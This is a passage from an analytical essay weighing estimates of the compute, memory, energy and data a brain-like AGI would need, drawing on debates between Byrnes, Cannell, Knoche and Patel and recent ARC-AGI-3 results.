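In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that training from scratch to adult level will take "maybe a couple weeks" on something like ten H100s. That is about five times faster than the 73 days calculated above. He expects a speed-up of at least a hundredfold over human childhood, partly because people spend time on things that a developer wouldn't care about. But cutting 20 years to two weeks requires a speed-up of about 500-fold. This is possible if 10¹⁴ is a generous upper bound, or if the program needs only four years' worth of experience.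 However, chips rarely run at full capacity for long, and at half capacity the 73-day estimate rises to nearly five months.

If Carlsmith's median is right, a project that would have taken one summer would take two years, unless the developers could get a hundred chips instead of ten. The difference would hardly matter to a large AI company, since even the top of Carlsmith's range requires only about three times what OpenAI spent on GPT-4 several years ago. Ajeya Cotra, who used Carlsmith's report to forecast when AI would arrive, did a similar calculation for 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she got 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

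All these figures are for one successful run of a finished algorithm. Developers would also need computing power for failed attempts, and the first version that worked would probably be inefficient. Greenblatt, in his reply to Byrnes, suggests that early versions might be roughly a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and so would first run on a very large cluster. Using Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the brain, 20 years of such a program would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again about three times the compute used to train GPT-4. Byrnes thinks researchers would fix most of the inefficiency early, because a few months' work on the code could shorten a year-long wait for results.

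The speed-up also requires experience to arrive a hundred times faster than it does in ordinary life, which human companions can't provide. Developers could instead run many copies at normal speed and combine what they learn, as they already do when they train a deep network on many examples at once. That would work less well for anything a learner has to study in a fixed order, such as arithmetic before algebra.

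### How much it has to remember

Byrnes estimates the brain's memory by comparing it with an LLM. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores knowledge that an LLM also has, such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person. A tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. As a check, he notes that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes. If anything, the estimate seems too high to him.

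This comes to about one bit for every thousand synapses. Byrnes offers some reasons why a brain might need so many synapses per bit. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches each handle a tiny part of the scene, and each probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an engineer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Synapses also do the brain's calculations, not just its storage, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

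In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes reckons that this much text might take only about 3 gigabytes, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusions because he had left plenty of room. But an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a program that needed the full 100 would not fit on the card he had in mind.

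Cannell thinks Byrnes should count synapses instead, regardless of what they store. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece. Cannell's own figure is about 1,000 GPUs (graphics processors, such as the RTX 4090 and H100). In the comments on Byrnes's post, he argues that a compact store of knowledge is always slow to use. For example, a program can save a three-dimensional scene as a small network, but it must then run the entire network to find the colour of a single point. If it saves the scene as a large index, it can look the point up almost at once. Cannell believes that the brain is like the index and an LLM is like the small network, so shrinking the brain's knowledge to 10 gigabytes would greatly increase the number of operations needed to use it.

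Byrnes tested this by comparing how many operations GPT-3 and the brain use per thought. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes perhaps 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A human thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP if it lasts 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of a cortex that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. GPT-3 therefore uses a tenth as many operations, whereas Byrnes would expect the brain to use fewer if its bulky storage were there to save work. Cannell redid the calculation with somewhat different numbers and found the two about equal. He thinks the brain's extra size lets it learn from much less text. The comparison is rough because a pass through GPT-3 and a human thought may not accomplish the same amount.

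Another commenter thought Byrnes had assumed his conclusion, because his estimate works only if an LLM from 2022 already stored everything needed for human-level language. The commenter saw how much capacity that takes as the hardest part of the question. Byrnes asked in return what the extra gigabytes could contain, given that small networks already recognise speech and control robots fairly well.

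Byrnes has since moved some way towards Cannell. In 2024 he wrote that he had confused the amount of information a learner ends up with and the capacity it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely guesses in case one turns out to be right, though it can discard most of them later. This matters a lot for brain-like AGI because, in his account, it never stops learning. He guesses that the extra capacity plays a part in less than 1% of the brain's signals, so the program could do most of its thinking from a small, compressed store. Nobody has written the algorithm he is guessing about, and the memory estimate is the least certain part of his case for the gaming PC.

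### Getting the numbers to the processor

Even when everything fits in memory, the processor has to fetch it. Most computers keep memory separate from the circuits that do arithmetic, and the link between them is slow. Cannell notes that GPUs in 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations a second but could fetch only about 10¹² bytes. Such a chip has to use each byte about a thousand times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

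Companies that run LLMs get around this by serving many people at once. The chip fetches a weight, applies it to all their conversations and then fetches the next. A computer that runs just one mind can't spread each fetch over many users. Cannell calculates that one mind with 10¹⁴ synapses would need to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes a second, as much as a hundred RTX 4090s can. He adds that GPUs are designed to multiply full grids of numbers. Neurons in the cortex connect to at most a tenth of their possible local partners, so the grid would be mostly zeros. Including the multiplications by zero, he estimates that the mind would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

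With Byrnes's numbers, the problem nearly disappears. An RTX 4090 could read through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times a second. He also doubts that a mind consults its entire memory for every thought. People often don't notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing, and then they see it immediately. If the brain searched all its memories several times a second, people wouldn't need such reminders.

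Cannell has a way around the bottleneck too. In his scheme, a thousand GPUs that together hold one brain-sized network run about a thousand copies of it at once, each at roughly human speed, and use every weight they fetch for all the copies. That works out at one GPU per mind, which is also Byrnes's figure, but the two disagree about the minimum hardware needed to start. Byrnes's estimate implies that a student could run a single AGI at home, while Cannell's implies that you would have to buy or rent about a thousand chips and would get about a thousand minds.

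A company could afford a thousand chips without much difficulty. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight A100s, the generation before the H100, for less than $10 an hour. At that price, a thousand would cost less than $1,250 an hour.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip avoids the bottleneck by storing each weight next to the circuit that uses it, much as a synapse does. Cannell illustrates the saving with a calculation. Suppose a GPU had to bring in 10¹⁵ bits, his estimate of what all the brain's synapses hold, from memory 3 centimetres away. Moving one bit by one nanometre takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so each pass would use:

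10¹⁵ bits × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 3,000 joules

Making a hundred passes through the weights each second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps its weights in place and moves only the signals between neurons, and there are about 10,000 times fewer signals than weights.

Cannell uses the same figure for wires in arguing that the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency. The brain has about a billion metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres. At 10 bits a second, signalling along all of it would take at least about 1 watt, and the whole brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. Some readers disputed the physics. One pointed out that an ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 metres for a few watts, which is much less energy per bit per nanometre than Cannell's figure. Cannell restated his case in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, partly in reply to a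 critic of the efficiency argument.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, brain-like AGI doesn't require neuromorphic chips. He expects that people could train it on GPUs, using about a kilowatt per mind, if they understood the rest of how the brain works. He thinks neuromorphic hardware would be necessary to get down to the brain's own 10 watts or so. He and Byrnes therefore agree that existing kinds of chip would be enough, and neuromorphic chips would mainly reduce the power needed.

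Neuromorphic chips are still far from matching the brain's size or energy efficiency. Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic systems, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It uses up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, announced in August 2025, has more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts. A human brain has roughly 800 times as many synapses as Hala Point. Enough Hala Points to match that number would draw about 2 megawatts, more than Cannell's thousand GPUs.

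### The electricity bill

Some people who doubt that AGI will ever matter argue that running it would take an impossible amount of power. Byrnes answers with a short sum. Suppose a computer needs a thousand times as much energy as the brain to do the same thinking, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts

20 kilowatts × $0.10 per kilowatt-hour = $2 an hour

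Cooling would add a little, but the total would still be below the minimum wage where he lives. At Cannell's kilowatt per mind, electricity would cost 10 cents an hour. If each mind needed a thousand dedicated H100s, at 700 watts each, it would cost $70 an hour, which is too much for routine office work but cheap for the work of a first-rate scientist.

Energy would be a more serious limit on the number of minds. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.5 terawatts. A billion minds at 20 kilowatts each would need 20 terawatts, almost six times as much. At 1 kilowatt each, they would need 1 terawatt, still more than a quarter of the world's supply. A company could therefore run the first brain-like AGI on quite inefficient hardware, but a population of billions would require much better chips or many new power stations.

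## Whether brains learn in a way that machines do not

The estimates of what one upbringing would cost assumed that a program could learn from about as much experience as a person gets in 20 years. Today's systems need far more. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Developers train the leading open LLMs on 15 to 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), at least 150,000 times as much. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026), Samuel Knoche gives a similar example from the strategy game StarCraft II. A person can become competitive at it in well under a year. AlphaStar, a program from Google DeepMind, studied about 18 years' worth of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of some 13,300 years before reaching Grandmaster level.

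People have much better sample efficiency than machines, meaning that they need less experience to reach a given skill. That might be because the brain uses a better learning method, or because people bring more knowledge and bigger networks to each task. In the second case, the brain's method could be no better than the ones machines use.

### More data or better learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks machines have hardly become better learners in recent years. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he argues that AI has advanced mainly because developers gave it more and better data. He even counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, because it in effect trains a model on the best of its own hundreds or thousands of attempts. This works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding, so companies first pay human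 experts for examples. Patel describes job listings for experts to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic securities filings. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts.

Patel also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Rivals can collect data by questioning a public model, but they can't discover a company's training tricks that way, so he infers that data matters more than the tricks. This is fairly weak evidence, since tricks also spread when researchers change jobs and publish papers. The expert examples are better evidence because, as Patel says, an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

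### What people already know

Knoche thinks most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Knoche compares driving lessons to fine-tuning, the short extra training that developers give a network that has already learned a lot.

Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a video game. They removed familiar cues from a simple game with platforms, ladders and monsters. In one version they drew meaningful objects as plain blocks. In others they added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that work alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side. When they masked the main object cues all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to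 over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes had little effect on a reinforcement-learning program that played a smaller game of the same kind, because it had never used those cues.

LLMs also learn quickly when their training covered related material. Knoche points out that an LLM can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. That weakens Patel's point about the hundred professors, at least for skills close to those covered in training.

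Dubey's experiment shows that people learn a new game fast because they know a lot, but it doesn't show how they came to know it. If they learned most of it as children, they still had to do so from a child's experience. Knoche's answer is that this experience is much richer than the count of words suggests, because children also see, hear and touch things. He estimates what the eyes deliver by the age of twelve, allowing only a fifth extra for the second eye because it sees nearly the same scene as the first:

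10⁶ nerve fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second

1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

At about 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, the child's eyes would have taken in about 15 times as much information as the largest open collections of text contain.

Byrnes replied that people blind from birth, and deafblind people, are basically as smart and competent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He recalls that vision and hearing make up more than 99.5% of what the senses send to the brain. If so, a deafblind child receives less than about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by the age of twelve, under a tenth of what the text holds. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people do, and are still fully intelligent. The essay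 *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, however, describes deaf and blind people as much worse at language tasks, though often normal at reasoning about new problems. It also objects to counting raw bits, because most of what people see is repetitive. Someone who stares at a computer screen all day receives a huge number of bits but little new information.

This is strong evidence that people don't need the huge flow of visual data to become intelligent. But deafblind people still have touch, and usually a great deal of patient teaching, so their case doesn't show that the brain could manage with very little sensory data of any kind and very little teaching.

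Children can also choose what to learn, whereas an LLM learns from whatever text its developers give it. In principle, a learner who always asks the most useful question could need far less data. But *Catapulting* notes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times, and that they often explore a new game more or less at random.

### Practising in imagination

Knoche thinks some of the difference comes from the learning method itself. When developers train an LLM with reinforcement learning, it learns from attempts it has actually made. A model-based learner can also practise by predicting how other attempts would go, so it can learn more from each real one.

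EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns Atari games this way. Before it acts, it samples a few possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses most of its remaining computation on the promising ones. It also reanalyzes old games with its latest model and learns from them again. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each game, its average score was 2.43, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The median was only 1.29, and the program beat the human in 15 of 26 games. It scored about 62,000 in *Asterix*, where the human scored 8,500, but only 100 in *Private Eye*, where the human scored roughly 70,000 and a player must search for a long time before earning any points.

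Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) learned Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to predict the video, then practised inside its own predictions without playing the real game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds this way, and it did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. A version given the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

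Byrnes accepts that imagined practice helps engineers who are short of data, but he doesn't think it makes programs resemble people. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed to play only 100 of them on a real board and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would find this interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. People can't fit in that much imagined practice. Someone replaying a chess game mentally mostly stops paying attention to everything else, so the replay takes time away from new experience. A reader wondered whether the brain might practise unconsciously and much faster than real life, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

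The same reader suggested that people get more from imagination because they plan in steps of any length. Someone planning a holiday thinks "fly to Rome" without picturing each footstep to the gate. Most learned world models predict one small step at a time. If this ability is what these models lack, it is fairly specific, and engineers may be able to add it to a system like Dreamer.

Knoche himself points to self-driving cars as a case where imagined practice hasn't been enough. Waymo and Tesla train their driving software inside learned world models, and Waymo's has driven billions of simulated miles, but both companies have also needed vast amounts of real driving data. Knoche thinks this is because the network has to fit in the car, which limits its size.

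### How far size can replace data

Tesla's Hardware 4, the computer in many of its cars, has 16 gigabytes of memory. That is room for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, while a human brain has around 150 trillion synapses. Larger networks generally learn more from each example. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in what AI researchers call the Chinchilla paper, measured this for text and fitted a formula:

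error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the error measures how badly the network predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the error that even a perfect network would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a network, and the third is the error from having too little data.

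Patel uses the formula to work out how much data an enormous network could save. Suppose the developers have divided a fixed amount of computing power between size and data in the best way. An extra 1% of either must then reduce the error equally, which makes the size term 0.28 ÷ 0.34 = 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term at all. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times what it was without making the total error any worse. Since the data term shrinks only as D^0.28, that allows a reduction in data of:

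1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5 times

Patel rounds this to ten. Knoche estimates that the brain is about 15 times larger than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This estimate uses a rumoured size for the model and counts each synapse as one weight. Under the formula, a network 15 times larger would still need about a quarter as much data. The gap in text is at least 150,000-fold, so size explains very little of it if the formula still holds at that scale.

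Network size matters more when a developer trains a small network on an unusually large amount of data. For a network with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a possible saving of about 55 times. Knoche's explanation is therefore more convincing for cars than for LLMs, although the formula was not designed for driving.

There are reasons to distrust the formula here. One reader of Patel's essay objected that people would be far worse than an LLM at guessing the next token, so the error may be a poor measure of understanding. Another pointed out that a small drop in error might make a model learn new things much faster. The formula also describes networks trained in the usual way. *Catapulting* speculates that a network with many trillions of weights might reach a different and more human-like kind of solution if its developers trained it in large, rapid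 steps on a small but varied dataset. Such a network would memorise little and perform poorly until near the end of training. If that worked, much of the brain's advantage would come from size after all, and from a training method that companies don't use.

### Built-in rewards and the price of saving data

The rewards people inherit from evolution may also direct them towards useful experience. Adam Marblestone has suggested that these rewards, such as those for curiosity and social approval, explain much of human sample efficiency. Curiosity is the clearest case. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from the score has almost nothing to learn from. The program Agent57 was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, and it beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari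 set.

Knoche thinks innate rewards explain a real part of the gap between brains and machines. Some, like curiosity, may be simple enough for engineers to rediscover, but evolution refined others over hundreds of millions of years, and replacing them would take a lot of computation. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards account for much of the gap.

Knoche expects that most other ways of saving data will also require more computation. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in an existing collection and trained a model to write one from the other. They then had it write new variations on the rest of the collection. Training on both the original text and the variations produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have produced, but finding the pairs and writing the variations took extra computing power.

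Lee and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce both the data and the computation needed for training. Before showing a network any text, they trained it on about 160 million tokens describing grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules. The network had to work out each rule to predict what came next. It then learned ordinary text, mathematics or code up to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from scratch. Starting with ten times as much web text instead gave worse results. Knoche expects researchers to run out of methods that reduce both, after which using less data will take more computation for each real example, in the form of planning, replay and imagined practice.

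Knoche concludes that the gap gives no reason to think that someone could train AGI on a gaming card, as Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1*, and no reason to think that deep learning lacks a major ingredient. The first conclusion weakens Byrnes's estimate less than it may seem to, because that estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does. The second is hard to assess because nobody has combined Knoche's factors and shown that they close the gap. Knoche himself says that nobody has yet built a learned world model that works across everything LLMs deal with. He thinks building one is a matter of adding and scaling a few components, while Byrnes expects the missing method to be a new paradigm.

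### A fair test, and a language from nothing

Byrnes also said that Knoche had misread him. He agrees that it makes no sense to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, but he meant that machines fall short even in a fair comparison. He says no known general learning program can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice with little instruction. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it already, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

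Knoche conceded that engineers lack a few ideas, especially about how to train a world model that carries over to new situations. But he gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, so no company could have put it in a car. This reasonably explains why nobody sells such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would work. Two years of driving is also still several hundred times more than 30 hours.

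Byrnes's other example involves no relevant training data. In the 1980s, deaf children in Nicaragua came together for the first time. Their parents could hear and didn't sign, so each child had probably invented a private set of gestures at home. Together the children developed Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has its own grammar. Byrnes argues that an LLM with random weights would never develop a language this way, because it would have no human language to imitate.

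One reader answered with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which programs moved around a simulated flat world and earned rewards for cooperating. The programs could send each other symbols that had no meaning at the start. They came to use particular symbols for actions and for the colours of landmarks, and combined them into messages meaning roughly "go to green". Byrnes said that these programs had almost nothing in common with LLMs, and that he had only meant to show that LLMs depend on imitation in a way that brains don't. The Nicaraguan sign language supports that point well. But it is weak evidence against deep learning as a whole, because the experiment shows that neural networks trained by reward can begin to invent a simple language. Their two-word messages were still far from a full human language.

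### How blame reaches a connection

Brains and artificial networks both have to work out which of their many connections to change after a mistake. Deep learning does this with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error.

Take a network with one unit in each layer. The input is 2 and the first weight is 3, so the middle unit passes on 6. The second weight is 0.5, so the output is 3, but the right answer is 5. If the error is half the square of the miss, then:

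slope for the second weight = miss × signal it received = −2 × 6 = −12

blame passed back to the middle unit = miss × second weight = −2 × 0.5 = −1

slope for the first weight = blame × signal it received = −1 × 2 = −2

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error. The program subtracts a hundredth of each slope from its weight, which raises the weights to 3.02 and 0.62, and the output rises from 3 to about 3.74. In a network with billions of weights, the program finds every slope in a single backward sweep.

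The second line of that calculation would be hard for a brain to carry out. It sends the error backwards through the same weight that carried the signal forwards, but synapses mostly carry signals one way. For the error to reach a neuron further back, the brain would need separate return connections with matching strengths. Backpropagation also runs its forward and backward passes separately and coordinates updates across many layers, and neuroscientists know of nothing in the brain that obviously does this. Knoche thinks the brain almost certainly uses a different method.

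Researchers have proposed learning rules that rely more on local information. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and its connections change according to how wrong the prediction was. Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle into a stable state, nudges its output towards the right answer, lets it settle again, and adjusts each connection by the difference between the two states. Target propagation trains extra connections to compute what each layer should have produced.

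None of these has replaced backpropagation in large systems. Knoche's review in June 2026 found that they don't match it on the workloads of leading AI companies. Many have to run the network several times before each update, need helper networks, or fall behind backpropagation as networks grow. *Catapulting* similarly concludes that every biologically plausible rule so far has done worse than backpropagation or at best about equally well. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, as saying of GPT-4 that "maybe it's actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

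The recent improvements Knoche found refine how programs use the slopes. Muon (2024) adjusts whole grids of weights in a more balanced way than Adam, which developers have relied on for about a decade. M3 (2025) builds on Muon and learns more from each example, but it needs more memory and computation for each step.

These results make it less likely that a better update rule explains a 150,000-fold gap. They don't rule it out, since nobody knows the brain's actual rule and the proposals may all be wrong. The proposed rules are also built to work within limits that a GPU doesn't have, such as noisy signals and slow communication between distant parts. If the brain's rule turns out to be a rough biological way of finding the same slopes, engineers would gain little by copying it.

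### Learning after deployment

Developers freeze an LLM's weights before release partly because updating them with what the model experiences in use tends to make it lose older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that companies can mostly do without such updates, because a model that can read a long record of its past work and look up its own notes will be good enough for most practical purposes.

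Byrnes doubts that notes can do this job and proposes an experiment to show why. Developers would train an LLM on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, or grids of numbers. They would then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it to solve problems the books don't cover and to develop the subject further. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail.

Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on one another. You can't understand an eigenvector without knowing how to multiply a matrix, and you can't learn that without knowing what a matrix is. An LLM passes its input up through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. He thinks there are too few layers to build up so many new concepts in one pass, and that the next pass has to start again from the bottom. In his view, the model would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. A student who spends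 months on the same books changes her brain as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week makes sense later.

One of Byrnes's critics agreed that current LLMs would fail, but not that LLMs always must. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so long written reasoning isn't limited by the number of layers. The model could write an explanation of matrices that suits the way it processes text and that later passes could use quickly. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes replied that no explanation could be good enough to teach the whole chain of concepts in one pass. Argument alone can't settle this, because it depends on how much a trained network can get from a well-written explanation.

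Engineers may also find good ways to let the weights change. Tandon and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn from a text by adjusting some of its weights as it reads. Knoche suspects that this kind of continual learning may not be far off, and thinks LLMs could probably automate much office work without it.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 test already measures how well AI learns something new during use. A program sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by trying actions. The score compares the number of actions the program takes with the number that first-time human players take (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means the program finished every level at least as efficiently as the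 human baseline.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% in September.

Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also with an adapter. Other results also suggest that poor memory between moves caused many of the early failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar changes on GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%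 by building a more elaborate system around it.

ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even if AI learned to finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median player who completed each level as its baseline. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. So in these games, an LLM now learns from less experience than a typical person does.

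Some of these systems learn by building a model of the game. Zeng and colleagues have an LLM guess the game's rules, write them as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan its next moves. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and patrol movements. This is planning in a learned world model, one of the things Knoche thought LLMs mostly lacked, though here the model consists of code for one small game.

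It also does not require a huge computer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition. The system ran a compressed open LLM on one graphics card for nine hours. The developers did not train any weights on the test games, and the system learned each game only by writing down confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts.

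These results support Knoche's view that a learner with enough background knowledge can pick up something new from very little data. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim about linear algebra, because a model can master one of the games without building up layers of new concepts over months. The games have fixed goals and a limited number of rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize also built them from basic ideas that a model already has. ARC Prize calls Astra's performance meaningful progress but does not consider it AGI.

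### What would settle it

The linear algebra experiment would be the most direct test of what an LLM can learn with frozen weights. It would be expensive, because developers would have to train a large model on data stripped of linear algebra and everything that depends on it, including much of physics, statistics and computer graphics. If the model then learned the subject from textbooks and kept extending it, Byrnes would be wrong about LLMs. If the model failed, one that could change its weights might still succeed.

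To find out whether brains have a learning principle that machines lack altogether, researchers would have to train a machine on roughly what a child experiences. The machine would start with random weights and receive about 100 million words and several years of sights, sounds and actions in varied settings, but no huge collection of human text. The researchers would then see whether it could hold a conversation, learn to drive in 30 hours and go on to master unfamiliar work. They would have to measure what it can do, because a low error at predicting words might mean little.

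*Catapulting* cites smaller experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. It concludes that in narrow tests like these, networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as animals do. If a larger version of Dreamer or EfficientZero passed the full test, even with enormous computing power, then known methods would be enough, and Byrnes's missing algorithm would at most reduce the computing power needed. If a new method passed and the known ones failed despite having the same experience and far more computation, Byrnes would be right. If the known methods failed and no new method passed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the designers might have chosen the wrong rewards or the wrong starting structure.

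## Why a working version could transform the world

If a machine could learn to talk, drive and master unfamiliar work from a child's worth of experience, its owners could use it for almost any job without redeveloping it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes infers this from the human brain, since the same basic design was enough for farming, science and spaceflight. Software can also do things a brain can't, such as copy itself, so he expects much larger effects than ordinary automation has had. He thinks human extinction is likely unless somebody first works out how to give such a program decent motives.

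### One program for every job

If a manufacturer wanted AI to take over its industrial design, economists who see AI as an ordinary technology would expect human engineers to do a lot of research and development to fit it to the task. People who expect LLMs to become AGI think other AIs will do that research. Byrnes thinks an AGI could learn the work itself, as it could learn to run a restaurant, so neither humans nor other AIs would have to do the research.

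The same disagreement comes up in robotics. Economists expect people to invent better software for controlling robots, the LLM researchers expect AIs to invent it, and Byrnes thinks the AGI itself would be that software.

If every occupation needs its own development project, AI will spread one occupation at a time, and automating some unusual jobs may never repay the cost. If Byrnes is right, employers would only have to train the program as they train new recruits, which would be as easy for rare jobs as for common ones.

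Blake Richards, who researches neuroscience and AI at McGill University, has doubted that any system could be so general. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats all others on every possible task. He accepts that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks that nobody cares about, and that humans prove human-level generality is possible. But he doesn't expect one system to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit.

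Byrnes answers in *Response to Blake Richards* that an AGI would need to be good at building systems that do these things, not at doing all of them itself. Working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, is similar work whether the problem is folding proteins or directing traffic. He imagines giving the young John von Neumann a computer cluster, the scientific literature and 30 years for each problem. Von Neumann might well have solved several of them.

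*Orthogonality is expensive* raises the related objection that many specialised systems might win out over a fully general one, because a system built for one kind of pattern can avoid work that a general system has to repeat each time. This is a good reason to expect specialised programs to survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that a general learner would matter, since it could write and use those programs, much as an engineer uses a calculator.

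### What software adds

It takes more than 20 years to raise and train each surgeon, but a program has to learn surgery only once, and then its owners can copy the file. Companies already copy LLMs this way, so copying is the most certain of the advantages. Byrnes pictures an AGI starting a chemical company, with one copy hiring staff while another looks for land. If the AGI were bad at advertising, it could train a different kind of AGI, modelled on the advertising executive David Ogilvy, and ask it for help.

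Byrnes suggests that copies doing different jobs could merge what they had learned by combining the changes to their weights. If a thousand copies each spent a month at a different firm, merging them might produce one program with a thousand months of experience. Developers already combine what many computers learn when they train a deep network, but those computers start each step with identical weights. Copies that had learned separately for a year might store the same idea in different places, and averaging their weights could damage both versions. Byrnes doesn't show how to avoid this.

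He also expects such programs to think perhaps a hundred times faster than people. He takes silicon chips to be about 10 million times faster than the brain's components. Even if programmers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing work among many parts, that would leave:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

A program that fast would do a year's thinking in less than four days. It would still have to wait for deliveries to arrive, experiments to run and people to speak.

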